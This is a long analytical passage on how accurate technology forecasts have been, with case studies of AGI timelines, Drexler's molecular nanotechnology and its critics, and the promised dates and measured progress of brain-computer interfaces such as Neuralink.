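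Sceptics sometimes say that forecasters predict AGI will arrive just early enough for them to live to see it. This idea is called the Maes–Garreau law, after the computer scientist Pattie Maes and the journalist Joel Garreau. Some futurists hope that advanced AI will cure ageing, which gives them a motive to expect it within their lifetimes.

In *How We're Predicting AI – or Failing To* (2012), Armstrong and Sotala used 95 published predictions of when AI would arrive to test the Maes-Garreau law, which holds that forecasters tend to predict a technology will arrive shortly before they expect to die. They compared the predicted dates with the forecasters' life expectancies. Counting how many forecasters expected to live to see AI would have proved little, because a healthy forty-year-old who expects it in twenty years will probably still be alive then, whatever motivated the prediction. If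 the law held, people of 30 would have predicted much longer waits than people of 60. Armstrong and Sotala found no cluster of predicted dates shortly before the forecasters' expected deaths.

They did find that people tended to put AI 15 to 25 years away, whenever they were writing. This is less damaging than wishfully predicting that AI will arrive before one dies, but it isn't reassuring either. A date in that range is soon enough to interest an audience, but few people will check the forecast when the date arrives. Honest forecasters could also give this range because they think several big problems remain, and their successors may repeat it when those problems turn out to be harder than they looked.

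Armstrong and Sotala's most quoted result, that experts' predictions looked just like everyone else's, was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced it to how they had built and read a spreadsheet, and both men agreed with her. Their collection therefore doesn't show whether AI researchers know more than the public. The dates that Simon and other experts gave were still wrong. The sample was also uneven, because it contained only people who had chosen to publish a date.

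### Goertzel's ten years

Ben Goertzel has given dates for AGI for two decades, and the early ones were conditional. In 2006 he gave a talk called "Ten Years to a Positive Singularity". The New Atlantis (2009) reported that at the 2009 Singularity Summit he said seven years were left, but its reporter noted that the original ten years had applied only "if we really tried". Both talks pointed to 2016, so Goertzel had not moved the date by 2009.

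AGI did not arrive by 2016. Whether that counts against Goertzel's forecast depends on whether people had really tried to build it, and he had not said how much effort would be enough. In those years he complained that none of his company's customers wanted to pay for the long and difficult work of building a system that could understand itself. Large technology companies, however, were spending heavily on AI well before 2016, though not on his designs. His defenders and critics can therefore disagree about whether the condition was met. A specific condition, such as "with $20 million a year for my project", would have let them settle that question.

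His later forecasts vary. In his talk for Big Think, he acknowledged that human-level AGI might be decades away. At the Beneficial AGI Summit in 2024, he said it could plausibly come within three to eight years, between 2027 and 2032. Over the 18 years from 2006 to 2024, his predicted date moved 11 to 16 years later, so the remaining wait shortened by much less than he had first expected. The 2024 forecast is easier to test because it doesn't depend on special effort, though people may argue about what counts as human-level.

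### Why the scores disagree

The table lists the main results with the rules used to produce them. The figure for long-range dated forecasts is from Fye and colleagues, as quoted by Kott and Perconti.

| Forecasts | Who marked them | What counted as right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kahn and Wiener's 100 innovations, 1967, for 2000 | Eight outside judges | An average mark of 2 or better out of five grades | Under 50% |
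| 81 statements of the 1990s on weapons in 2020 | Ten army scientists | In existence anywhere by 2020, with partial credit | 76% |
| Dated technology forecasts, more than ten years ahead | Fye and colleagues | Close to the predicted year | 14% |
| Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 | Kurzweil | His own judgement that they were exactly right | 78% |
| 105 of Kurzweil's predictions for 2019 | 34 volunteers | True or weakly true | 24% |

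These percentages can't be ranked against each other, because each group answered different questions. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) examined such studies to see how far to trust forecasts of ten years or more, and concluded that little could be learned from them. Many old forecasts are too imprecise to score, and even a precise one may be uncheckable if nobody kept the necessary records. Forecasters rarely gave probabilities, so nobody can test their calibration. There is also usually no simple alternative method to compare the forecasts with, so nobody knows how hard the questions were.

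The last problem, and the most serious for anyone who wants a single verdict, is that whoever scores the predictions has to guess how likely they looked at the time, after already seeing how they turned out. This matters because getting half of them right is remarkable if each had a one in ten chance, but not if each had an even chance.

In *The track record of futurists seems fine*, a post on his blog Cold Takes, Open Philanthropy co-founder Holden Karnofsky assessed old predictions by three science-fiction writers, many of them for fifty or more years ahead. Isaac Asimov got about half right, including some that were far from obvious. Arthur C. Clarke's rate was similar, but his successes were less striking. Robert Heinlein got about 35% right, and Karnofsky thought his successes unimpressive. Karnofsky concluded that such people were neither infallible nor guessing blindly, but he admitted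 that there is no clear benchmark for "fine" and that other readers might judge the same predictions differently.

Dan Luu, a software engineer, scored a wider group of well-known futurists and, by contrast, concluded that their record was bad. The physicist Michio Kaku got 3% right. The designer Buckminster Fuller had made too few checkable predictions to rate. Those of the trend-watcher John Naisbitt were too vague to score, although Luu thought Naisbitt better than most on the big picture. Luu found that the weakest forecasters relied on a favourite field, such as quantum physics or biotechnology, and assumed that it would keep improving exponentially and solve almost everything. He thought that this should make people more doubtful about today's long-range forecasts too.

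Luu's result is a good reason to distrust a forecaster who applies one big idea to everything. It is weaker evidence against a forecaster who works on a narrow question, states a probability and explains the reasoning. Karnofsky thought that the writers he examined had put much less work into their predictions than people now put into forecasts about AI, which makes the old scores a poor guide to the new forecasts. The extra work may make today's forecasts more accurate, but it doesn't guarantee that. Gordon and Helmer's panels answered four rounds of questionnaires and still expected a permanent base on the Moon by 1984.

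### A better record in politics

Some long-range forecasts avoided most of these faults. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues examined forecasts that experts made in 1988 and 1997 about questions such as which countries would acquire nuclear weapons and whose borders would change. The experts gave probabilities, the questions were fairly clear, and the researchers could compare specialists with experts on other parts of politics.

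The results were surprisingly good. On nuclear weapons, *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* gives scores of 0.97 for specialists and 0.89 for generalists over 25 years. A score of 0.97 means that if you pick at random one case in which the event happened and one in which it didn't, there is a 97% chance that the specialists gave the first a higher probability. Guessing would score 0.5. Border changes were harder to predict, and even the five-year forecasts scored only 0.86. The specialists' lead on nuclear weapons grew as the forecasts reached further ahead, though Wise's study of inventions would suggest the opposite.

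One explanation is that the questions were easy. Most countries have never tried to build a bomb, and those that do usually need many years and leave signs that a specialist will notice. The score also measures only whether forecasters ranked the cases correctly, not whether they were well calibrated. Someone who gave a 4% chance to every country that later built a bomb and 2% to every other country would get a perfect 1.0, even though 4% was far too low.

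AGI is harder to forecast than the spread of nuclear weapons. A specialist in 1988 could compare Pakistan, which already had a weapons programme, with dozens of countries that had none, and could check how long earlier nuclear powers had taken. Forecasters of AGI have no earlier cases to compare, and their main uncertainty is how much work remains rather than who will build it.

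## Molecular nanotechnology: forecasts since 1986

Forecasters of molecular nanotechnology have no earlier cases to learn from either. Eric Drexler described it for general readers in *Engines of Creation* in 1986, and people have been forecasting dates for it ever since. Most of those dates have passed, and nobody has built the molecular assembler at the centre of the book.

### What Drexler proposed

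That machine, the assembler, would be like a factory smaller than a living cell. In Drexler's description, quoted in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004), conveyor belts inside the device would carry parts between tiny machines, and arms on the outside would build copies of the whole device "an atom or a section at a time". An assembler of a million atoms might have ten thousand moving parts, each made of about a hundred atoms.

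The arms would work by positional chemistry, also called mechanosynthesis. In ordinary chemistry, molecules drift in a liquid and react when they happen to collide in the right way. The chemist chooses the ingredients and the temperature, but not which molecule meets which. An assembler would hold a reactive molecule and press it against a chosen spot on the object it was building. The push could supply energy that the reaction needed, and the arm would then pull away, leaving some of the molecule's atoms behind. Chemistry would still limit what an assembler could make, and *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* quotes Drexler's warning that assemblers "will not be able to build everything that could exist".

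In *Nanosystems* (1992), a much more technical book, Drexler replaced the free-floating assembler with a desktop factory. He calculated that its smallest arms could position molecules to within about 0.1 nanometres, less than the width of most atoms, and perform a million operations a second. According to *A Technical Review Of Nanosystems*, later chapters cover mechanical computers, the sorting of molecules and complete manufacturing systems. The factory would join small parts into larger ones in stages. Drexler's example in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* is a car made from a thousand pieces, each made from a thousand smaller pieces, and so on. Ten such stages would be enough to build a car from molecules, since 1,000¹⁰ is 10³⁰ and a one-tonne car contains roughly 10²⁸ atoms.

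Drexler allowed about three hours for the factory to make a one-kilogram object. A kilogram of carbon contains about 5 × 10²⁵ atoms. An arm that places a million atoms a second would place about 10¹⁰ in that time, so the factory would need about five thousand trillion arms. Nobody could make that many one by one, which is why the proposal depends on machines that make more machines.

Drexler's calculations are about what the laws of physics allow. In *My Critique Of Drexler*, published on Overcoming Bias, Robin Hanson praised them but pointed out that they are little help in predicting how soon anyone will reach those limits. Technology could improve at its present rate for centuries before reaching them. Hanson guessed that researchers had come 10–30% of the way in the 27 years since Drexler's first book. At a steady pace, they would reach the limits between 2076 and 2256. Progress may well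 not be steady, but the range shows how far apart two people's dates can be even if they agree about the physics.

### The dates so far

Readers of Drexler's *Engines of Creation* disagree about when it predicted assemblers would arrive. Peter McCluskey, in *Drexler's Nanotech Forecast* (Bayesian Investor, 2022), thinks Drexler predicted them within 30 years, or by 2016. The roboticist Hans Moravec, who reviewed the book when it was new, understood the estimate as under fifty years, or before 2036.

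Drexler was more definite in 1994, according to the Foresight Institute, which he had co-founded. He said it was conservative to plan on 20 years if you were counting on the benefits, and on 10 if you feared competitors would get there first. This is sensible advice, because a hospital waiting for a cure should allow for a late arrival, and an army worried about an enemy's weapon should allow for an early one. But the range is narrow. If he meant a 10% chance of arrival within ten years and a 10% chance of arrival after twenty, the same kind of lognormal curve as for the five-to-thirty forecasts gives only about a 0.1% chance that nobody would have succeeded by 2026.

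By 2003 he seems to have become more cautious. A listener at one of his talks understood him to mean that assemblers would become possible within perhaps fifty years (Idle Words, 2003).

Others were bolder. In April 2005 the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, a small non-profit, wrote on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies that general-purpose molecular manufacturing was likely within ten years. Its staff felt safe forecasting nanotechnology because they were experts on it, but declined to forecast AGI, which was outside their expertise. Kurzweil's date for nanotechnology was 2025, and J. Storrs Hall, a former president of the Foresight Institute, expected desktop nanofactories in the 2020s. In 2013 the science historian James Burke imagined kits for a self-copying "nano-fabricator" going out across the world in 2040.

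| Forecaster | Forecast | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Drexler, 1986 | Assemblers within 30 years (McCluskey's reading) or under fifty (Moravec's) | Wrong on the first reading, open on the second |
| Drexler, 1994 | Plan on 10 or 20 years | Both dates have passed |
| Drexler, 2003 | Within perhaps fifty years | Open until 2053 |
| Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, 2005 | Likely within ten years | Wrong |
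| Kurzweil, 2005 | Most likely to appear in 2025, and in widespread use by the late 2020s | The first date has passed and the second looks very unlikely |
| Hall | Desktop nanofactories in the 2020s | None yet, with three years left |
| Burke, 2013 | Kits in 2040, and a fabricator for everyone by 2042 | Open |

James Lewis of the Foresight Institute looked back over several of these dates in 2018. He saw no sign that anyone was close to such a device, and wondered whether it would always seem to be about 20 years away.

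Drexler did better with hypertext than with nanotechnology. In a discussion of *How and why to read Drexler on AI*, one comment credits him with predicting in 1986 that a global hypertext system would be available within a decade, as the World Wide Web was. People could already use small hypertext systems in 1986, so he was forecasting the growth of something that worked. He had no small assembler to start from when he forecast nanotechnology. The same comment adds that he has almost stopped giving dates. Another reader in the discussion called his long-term predictions extremely poor.

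### Fat fingers, sticky fingers and enzymes

Drexler's most prominent critic was Richard Smalley, who had shared a Nobel Prize for discovering fullerenes (cage-shaped carbon molecules). In *Scientific American* in September 2001, Smalley argued that assemblers were impossible for two reasons. The "fat fingers" problem was that an assembler would have to control every atom near the reaction, not only the one it was adding. That would take many fingers, which would not all fit because they would be made of atoms themselves. The "sticky fingers" problem was that an atom might bond to the finger carrying it and not come off.

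Baum (2003) explains in *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* that Smalley also thought talk of nanotechnology's dangers threatened public support for the whole field. The Foresight Institute goes further and presents Smalley's article as an attempt to protect government funding.

Drexler replied in a 2003 open letter, which *Chemical & Engineering News* printed that December with three further letters. He wrote that he had never proposed such fingers. His assemblers would position reactive molecules rather than single atoms, and enzymes and ribosomes, the cell's molecular machines, already build things precisely without fingers.

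Smalley welcomed Drexler's admission that fingers wouldn't work, but argued that larger building blocks would make the problem worse because each has more atoms to control. He agreed that something like an enzyme could do precise chemistry. But enzymes work in water, he said, so an assembler that used them could not make anything that is unstable in water, and living things have never made a crystal of silicon or a piece of steel. If Drexler meant an enzyme that worked without water, Smalley asked him to explain this new chemistry. He also asked how the assembler would detect and correct its mistakes.

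Drexler answered that his factories would contain no enzymes and would bring molecules together with conveyors and positioning devices rather than water and random motion. The atoms within each molecule would not need holding because they are already bonded to their neighbours. Keeping other molecules away would prevent most unwanted reactions, and if a reaction still gave the wrong product, the engineer could choose a different position or molecule. He considered errors and breakdowns to be systems engineering problems, which factories already handle with measures such as spare parts and backup machines.

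In his last letter, Smalley wrote that pushing two molecules together would usually produce some reaction, but not the one you wanted. He compared it to trying to make two people fall in love by pushing them together. He had seen no convincing argument that more than "a very, very short list" of reactions would work reliably.

Drexler had the better of the argument about fingers, because Smalley was attacking a design that Drexler hadn't proposed. Smalley was also wrong to suggest that precise chemistry needs a liquid such as water. In a June 2004 letter, reproduced in the Foresight Institute's *Drexler challenges opponents of nanotechnology*, Drexler wrote that he knew of no scientist willing to endorse that claim. But Smalley's objection that only a short list of reactions would work was serious. Only experiments could show how many reactions work when a machine pushes molecules together,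 and very few had been done by 2003.

### The 2006 review and the 2007 roadmap

The US Congress had meanwhile asked the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, to examine the question as part of a review of federal nanotechnology research. The topic took up four pages of the council's 2006 report. According to Open Philanthropy, the committee identified no specific flaw in Drexler's calculations but didn't accept them as a reliable guide to what such factories could do. It concluded that the factories' range of reactions, error rates, speed and efficiency "cannot be reliably predicted at this time", and recommended that the government fund experiments to test the theory. Britain's Royal Society had been more dismissive in an earlier report, saying there was no evidence in the peer-reviewed literature that such machines were possible.

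Drexler (2006), in *Engines of Creation 2.0*, welcomed the American report as the first informed judgement in twenty years. The report took the subject seriously but did not support anyone's forecast dates. If nobody can predict how fast or accurately a factory would work, it is very hard to say when one will be good enough to use.

The following year, the Foresight Institute, the research organisation Battelle and the Waitt Family Foundation published their *Technology Roadmap for Productive Nanosystems* to set out the research, across several disciplines, that would lead from the nanotechnology of the time to atomically precise manufacturing. Experts still disagree about the best route. Drexler and the physicist Richard Jones told Open Philanthropy that they favoured the "soft" route, which starts with self-assembling biological molecules. The physicist Philip Moriarty preferred the "hard"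 route, which starts with microscopes that move atoms.

### What laboratories can build

The soft route, which includes DNA origami, has produced much larger structures. Drexler wrote that by 2006 researchers could design and make a DNA structure of a million atoms in a single working day. His imaginary assembler of 1986 had the same number of atoms. But the DNA structures are soft frameworks that assemble themselves in water, not machines that can build other things to order.

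Designed proteins are closer to what Drexler had in mind, because his first paper, in 1981, proposed using them as the first molecular machinery. Protein design was very difficult for about forty years, until AI made it much easier. Researchers can now design a protein that folds into a chosen shape and sticks to a chosen target. They have not yet designed a set of proteins that can follow instructions and build an arbitrary object, atom by atom.

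On the hard route, IBM researchers spelled out their company's name with single atoms in 1989. Techno-Science's *Esta IA constrói um material, molécula por molécula* (2026) describes how an AI system at Oak Ridge National Laboratory arranged 37 carbon monoxide molecules in a honeycomb on copper. The system chose which molecules to push and learned from its failures, and the result had an electronic property of graphene, as the researchers intended. The job took about 900 moves and more than 25 hours, and a person sometimes had to repair the microscope's tip. The molecules only rest on the copper, so the system did not build a solid object. Physics World's *Electron beams rearrange atoms in a 3D crystal* (2026) reports a method that works inside a solid by shifting whole columns of atoms, but it only rearranges an existing crystal.

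The closest work to Drexler's proposal comes from CBN Nano Technologies in Ottawa, an offshoot of a company that prints banknotes, whose researchers include Freitas and Merkle. A scanning tunnelling microscope normally has a sharp metal tip above a flat sample. In *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication*, Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues (2025) reversed this arrangement by placing a flat silicon chip above a surface on which specially made molecules stand upright. Each molecule acts as a tip for the microscope and can also transfer atoms to or from the chip.

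In *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026) used this method to place carbon atoms in pairs at 4 degrees above absolute zero. They covered the chip with hydrogen, which stops the silicon from reacting, and removed two hydrogen atoms where they wanted the carbon. They stripped a protective iodine atom from one of the upright molecules, lined it up with the gap and switched off the voltage. Then they moved the chip closer in tiny steps until the carbon bonded to the silicon. When they pulled the chip back, the carbon came off the molecule and stayed on the chip.

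This worked in 184 of 197 attempts, or 93%. Cowie and colleagues also added carbon pairs to earlier ones to make four-atom chains, which nobody had reported before. Their largest pattern was an X of 18 carbon atoms.

The company's other experiments are a good test of the dispute between Drexler and Smalley. Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, tried the same tool on silicon without the hydrogen. It left its carbon behind in only 107 of 197 attempts, and often pulled a silicon atom out of the chip instead. The carbon's bond to the tool was almost exactly as strong as its new bond to the silicon, so it was hard to predict which would break. This resembles the problem Smalley called "sticky fingers". Blue and colleagues then changed one atom in the core of the tool and shortened its legs. The new tool removed a silicon atom in all 163 attempts.

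Drexler had written that engineers could deal with a wrong product by changing the conditions or the molecule, and both changes worked here. Smalley's list has grown but is still short. The company's tools can add a pair of carbon atoms and remove a silicon or hydrogen atom, while the kind of factory Drexler described would need many more operations.

They would also have to be far more reliable. Suppose someone wanted to build a million-atom assembler by placing 500,000 pairs of atoms. For an even chance of finishing without a mistake, no more than about one placement in 720,000 could fail. In the most reliable step that Cowie and colleagues reported, 2 of 73 failed, a failure rate about 20,000 times too high. Blue and colleagues did remove a stray silicon atom after one mistake, so perhaps not every step has to be perfect. Speed is also a problem. Drexler's arms would make a million moves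 a second, but the AI system at Oak Ridge needed about a minute for each, and at that rate 500,000 placements would take almost a year.

Even Biostasis' *Mechanosynthesis*, which considers the results important, states that they do not amount to an assembler. The company's plan was more ambitious. Henderson's *Canadian Bank Note Company poised for further diversification* (2019) reported that it was starting a five-year, $220 million project to commercialise technology for atomically precise manufacturing. The Government of Canada contributed $40 million, and its announcement, *Minister Bains announces investment that will position Canada as global leader* (2019), referred to becoming the first in the world to do this. Two years after the five-year period ended, Blue and colleagues still described their technique as a prerequisite for eventual products.

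The word "nanofabricator" is already as ambiguous as "nanotechnology". *ATLANT 3D Scales Atomic-Level Additive Manufacturing for Chips and AI* describes the Nanofabricator Pro, which ATLANT 3D launched in 2026. The machine deposits very thin layers of material so that researchers can test them for use in chips and sensors, but it can't make everyday objects such as chairs, or copy itself.

### Runaway replicators

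The most famous forecast about the effects of molecular nanotechnology is that tiny machines might copy themselves out of control and consume the living world, turning it into "grey goo". *Engines of Creation* calculated that if each machine copied itself every 1,000 seconds, their number would double 36 times in ten hours, from one to more than 68 billion. In less than two days, the copies would outweigh the Earth.

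Replicators would run out of energy and materials long before they outweighed the Earth. The descendants of a bacterium that divides every 20 minutes would also outweigh the Earth within two days if they never ran out of food, but bacteria have existed for billions of years without doing so. The danger therefore depends on whether the machines could replicate using ordinary plants, soil and sunlight. Drexler wrote in 1986 that sensibly designed replicators would need specially prepared materials, which would make them harmless outside the factory.

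Drexler later concluded that tiny self-replicating machines were unnecessary because a desktop factory would be simpler and more efficient. That makes an accident much less likely, since a fixed factory can't move around to find raw materials. He still thought runaway replicators were physically possible, but he told Open Philanthropy's researchers around 2015 that someone would have to design them deliberately. Chris Phoenix of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology thought somebody probably would try eventually, though both men expected other dangers to come first.

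The original forecast depended on a particular design, and it became much less convincing when the designer found a better one. This will probably happen often when people forecast the effects of a machine that nobody has built. But by then the public had heard about grey goo. Drexler believes this fear led American officials to keep his whole proposal out of their nanotechnology programme, so the warning may have helped to delay the technology.

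### Abundance and arms races

Drexler has also forecast extremely cheap goods. In 2006 he wrote that a ten-kilogram factory could make ten kilograms of products in a few hours, with raw materials as the main cost. At a dollar a kilogram, solar-electric sheeting would cost about one cent per square metre and a powerful computer about ten cents, excluding shipping and handling.

Strauss made a similar forecast about nuclear electricity, and was wrong because fuel was only a small part of the bill. Drexler has a better answer to this objection, because factories that build more factories would make the equipment cheap too. But the customer would still have to pay for design, installation and land. With a new medicine, for example, the chemicals in a pill often cost very little, while the research and clinical trials cost a great deal.

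Other forecasts went much further. The Foresight Institute has described a family van that could reach orbit and medical robots that would reverse ageing. Burke expected that by 2103 abundance would have removed the need for government and most of the reasons for crime. Drexler's prices follow from a mechanism that engineers can examine, but Burke's forecast depends on what people would do once goods were nearly free, and they might still want courts to settle disputes between neighbours.

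The military forecasts are more plausible. If a factory could copy itself and make almost any device from cheap materials, a country could quickly produce huge numbers of drones, or centrifuges for enriching uranium. Phoenix thought this could start an arms race, or tempt one country to stop another by force. Drexler told Smalley that failing to develop the technology would amount to "unilateral disarmament".

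Franck and colleagues used the same kind of reasoning when they correctly predicted a nuclear arms race in 1945. The incentive to race for assemblers would be just as strong, but no race has begun. In 1945 governments were about to see the bomb work, whereas few officials have believed that assemblers were close. The forecast may still be right, but it can't be tested until somebody has a machine that governments would compete to build.

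### Why it is late

Jones told Open Philanthropy that progress had been slow mainly because the science is difficult, though he admitted that ambitious projects struggle to get funding. A commenter on *Drexler's Nanotech Forecast* agrees that Drexler underestimated how much basic science remained.

Drexler puts more of the blame on politics. He wrote that when the United States launched its National Nanotechnology Initiative, the organisers took care to "spend not one dime" on molecular manufacturing. Researchers working on particles and coatings had adopted the word "nanotechnology" and didn't want the public to expect miracles or monsters from their work. The New Atlantis reported that politicians thought they were paying for Drexler's vision, while the industry had more modest products in mind, such as stain-resistant trousers.

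McCluskey adds an economic reason. Private investors would have to wait perhaps ten or twenty years for a return, and might not get one even then, because people would use the first assemblers to make better ones and the profits could go to whoever came later. He compares this with early operating systems, which did little to help IBM and Bell Labs against Microsoft and Apple. Each generation of computer chips was useful enough to sell, and the sales paid for the next, but a partly developed assembler isn't useful to anyone, so there would be no sales to fund the rest of the work.

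McCluskey also thinks that Drexler's 1986 forecast assumed a government able to run something like the Manhattan Project, and that the United States lost this ability after about 1969. If so, the forecast had an unstated condition, like Goertzel's ten-year forecast for AGI. It is hard to check whether a large project would have succeeded, but two cases provide some evidence.

Many scientists wanted protein design for medicine, and it had much more support than assemblers, but it still took about forty years to become easy. CBN had a $220 million plan and a team devoted to the goal, and had built a pattern of 18 carbon atoms by 2026. Its project was much smaller than the Manhattan Project and followed only one route. But if lack of money had been the main obstacle, we would expect the people who had some to have made faster progress. The difficulty of the science therefore seems to explain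 more of the delay, though the lack of money and markets probably made it longer.

### Has AI changed the dates?

Drexler thinks AI has removed one of the main obstacles to molecular nanotechnology. In *AI has unblocked progress toward generative nanotechnologies* (AI Prospects, dated to March 2024 by *AI has unblocked progress toward advanced nanotechnology*), he argued that AI had opened the protein-design path he first proposed in 1981. He did not say when the technology would arrive. He warned that the chain of further developments "remains long", with several generations of materials and devices still to come, and expected AI to determine how fast the design work goes.

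AI will shorten the wait less if much of the work is in the laboratory. Suppose the remaining work would take 30 years without AI, 60% of it spent on design and 40% on experiments that must be done one after another. If AI made the design a hundred times faster but didn't speed up the experiments, the work would still take about 12 years. AI can also run experiments, as it did at Oak Ridge, but the microscope there still needed about a minute for each move.

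Others expect much faster change. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) quotes the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra, who thinks a vast population of superhuman AI agents would probably develop technologies like molecular nanotechnology within a year or two. Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI trends, finds it plausible that AI could improve very quickly once it automates AI research, but points out that almost nobody has worked out how hard the nanotechnology would be to build. It suggests that researchers define a specific machine, assume a certain number of AI workers with certain abilities, and estimate how long they would need to build it.

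Epoch AI defends this kind of work with two successes. In 1903 Konstantin Tsiolkovsky calculated that liquid-fuel rockets could reach the speeds needed for space travel, 41 years before one reached space, and Arthur C. Clarke described communications satellites about 19 years early. Epoch AI admits that it picked examples that support its case. Both examples also show only that a technology was possible, as *Nanosystems* tried to do for assemblers, and not when it would arrive.

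Cotra's forecast ties the date of nanotechnology to the date of superhuman AI. Combined with Ord's median of 2038 for transformative AI, it implies molecular nanotechnology in about 2040. Burke's date is close to that, but Burke didn't rely on superhuman AI to do the work. If the AI comes ten years late, so will the nanotechnology. If Cotra has underestimated the laboratory work, nanotechnology could be late even if the AI arrives on time.

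## Brain-computer interfaces: dated promises and measured progress

Forecasters of brain-computer interfaces have an advantage over forecasters of molecular assemblers, because the basic device exists and laboratories have measured its speed for more than twenty years. But the best-known predicted dates have slipped, and extrapolations from the measurements could differ by a factor of thousands.

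### From nerve cells to a cursor

Nerve cells, or neurons, signal to one another with brief electrical pulses called spikes. An electrode close to a neuron picks up each spike as a small change in voltage. Most implants for paralysed people record from the motor cortex, the part of the brain that controls movement. Its neurons still fire when a person tries to move a hand, even if the signal never reaches the muscles.

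Software then has to learn what the firing means. The user watches a cursor cross a screen and tries to move with it, while the software records which neurons fire faster for which direction. Suppose one electrode picks up 40 spikes a second when the user tries to move right and 10 when trying to move left. A later reading of 38 suggests a move to the right. A single neuron is unreliable, so the software combines readings from many electrodes. It updates the cursor many times a second.

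*A roadmap to navigate the future of neural engineering* (Grill, Chestek and colleagues, 2026) describes how awkward these interfaces still are. Most human studies have used the Utah array, a grid of 64 to 100 silicon needles. It more often has about 20 useful channels than 100, and its signals get worse over the years. The size of a neuron's recorded spikes changes by an average of 35% from one day to the next, probably because the brain moves slightly, so the software often needs daily retraining. Users have also had wires coming through their skin.

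Neuralink's implant sends brain signals out by radio instead of through wires. *Inside Neuralink, Elon Musk’s mysterious brain chip startup* (Kahn and Vanian, 2022) describes a coin-sized disc that sits in a hole in the skull and processes the signals before transmitting them. A robot sews 64 flexible threads into the brain, each with 16 electrodes, for a total of 1,024.

Speech implants apply the same method to the neurons that control the lips, tongue and voice. The user tries to speak, the software identifies the attempted sounds, and a language model picks the most likely words. These devices decode attempted movements, which is much easier than decoding ideas.

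### Bits per second and words per minute

A bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely options. Choosing one square out of four takes two bits, and choosing one out of 1,024 takes ten. Someone who picks the right square out of 1,024 once a second is therefore sending 10 bits per second. Researchers usually make the test stricter by penalising mistakes. In a common version, the speed is

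log₂(*N* − 1) × (correct choices − wrong choices) ÷ seconds,

where *N* is the number of targets. A user who makes 50 correct choices and 2 wrong ones in a minute, on a screen with 36 keys, scores 5.13 × 48 ÷ 60, or about 4.1 bits per second. A user who is wrong as often as right scores zero.

People without disabilities average 8 to 10 bits per second with a mouse, according to Tesla Mag (2026), a French site that compiles Neuralink's announcements. Several Neuralink users have reached that range. *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (Tesla North, 2026) reports that one of them, Nick, passed 10 bits per second in his first week.

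*Think Fast*, a paper from the rival company Paradromics, reports a much higher rate of over 200 bits per second for the company's own implant. Paradromics measured this in sheep, by playing them sounds and decoding which ones they had heard. The test shows how much information the hardware can carry out of a brain, but a person who has to decide what to send next will be slower.

Words per minute is the more useful measure for conversation, as long as the error rate is reported with it. In 2023, Stanford researchers decoded a woman's attempts to speak at 62 words per minute (Wu Tsai Neuro, *Brain chip helps voiceless patient communicate at 62 words per minute*). But their system got about one word in four wrong when it used a large vocabulary.

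The best result since then is slightly slower but far more useful. UC Davis Health's *Brain-computer interface enables independent, accurate communication for man living with ALS* (2026) describes Casey Harrell, who has amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that gradually paralyses the body. In 2023 a surgeon implanted arrays with 256 electrodes in his brain. Over nearly two years he used the system at home for more than 3,800 hours without researchers present. He averaged 56 words per minute, and in controlled tests with a vocabulary of 125,000 words, the system got over 99% of words right.

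Small differences in word accuracy greatly change how many sentences contain no mistakes. Harrell's sentences averaged about 11 words. If mistakes fall at random, about 90% of such sentences have none at 99% accuracy. At 97%, the same team's earlier result, the share is about 72%, and at 76% it is only 5%. Harrell rated 92% of his sentences as accurate or mostly correct. A forecaster who tracked only speed would have seen no progress between the Stanford and UC Davis systems.

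Typing by implant is slower. Brown University's *Brain computer interface enables rapid communication for two people with paralysis* (2026) reports a top speed of 22 words per minute, with 1.6% of words wrong, after as few as 30 practice sentences. Neuralink users have typed at up to 40 words per minute by imagining finger movements. The company is aiming for 140 words per minute, about the speed of conversation, with its speech implant.

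### Musk's dates

Elon Musk co-founded Neuralink in 2016. His earliest forecasts for it are in Wait But Why's *Neuralink and the Brain’s Magical Future*, an April 2017 blog post that draws on interviews with Musk and his colleagues. He expected a product for people with severe brain injuries in about four years, and use by people with no disability in 8 to 10 years. Reuters' *U.S. regulators rejected Elon Musk’s bid to test brain chips in humans* lists his later dates for a first human trial. The table adds two newer forecasts.

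| Date of forecast | What Musk expected or hoped for | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| April 2017 | A medical product in about four years | None on sale by December 2026 |
| April 2017 | Use by people with no disability in 8 to 10 years | Not yet. The range ends in 2027 |
| July 2019 | Approval for human trials by the end of 2020 | May 2023 |
| February 2021 | First human trials later that year | January 2024 |
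| April 2022 | First human implant that year | January 2024 |
| November 2022 | First human implant in six months | January 2024 |
| August 2024 | Ten people with implants by the end of the year | Three, and twelve by September 2025 |
| December 2025 | High-volume production in 2026 | 21 users in January 2026, over 30 in November |

For Musk's four forecasts about human trials, the actual wait was 2.3 to 3.3 times as long as he predicted. One long delay caused all four errors, so they are not independent. Musk hedged some of the forecasts with phrases such as "if things go well" and "aspirationally", which made them partly targets, but investors and patients heard them as dates. Kahn and Vanian report that despairing patients wrote to Neuralink and that some employees worried Musk was raising hopes too high.

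Neuralink had very little chance of meeting its first two trial dates. According to Reuters, it didn't ask the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for permission until early 2022, after both dates had passed. The FDA refused because it was worried that the lithium battery might fail, the threads might move to other parts of the brain, and surgeons might not be able to remove the device without damaging tissue.

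The worry about the threads was reasonable, because some of them pulled out of the brain of the first patient, Noland Arbaugh, after his operation in January 2024. Neuralink made changes and says the signal improved in 18 of the next 20 people.

Musk's forecast that people with no disability would be able to use the device in 8 to 10 years runs until April 2027, but it looks very unlikely to come true. Neuralink's president now plans to start implanting devices in healthy people by 2030, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Calls Neuralink 'Jesus-Level Technology'*. If Musk's forecast slips by the same factor as the forecasts about trials, healthy people will start using the device between about 2035 and 2050. This correction is crude because it is based on a single delay, but it is probably a better guide than his original range.

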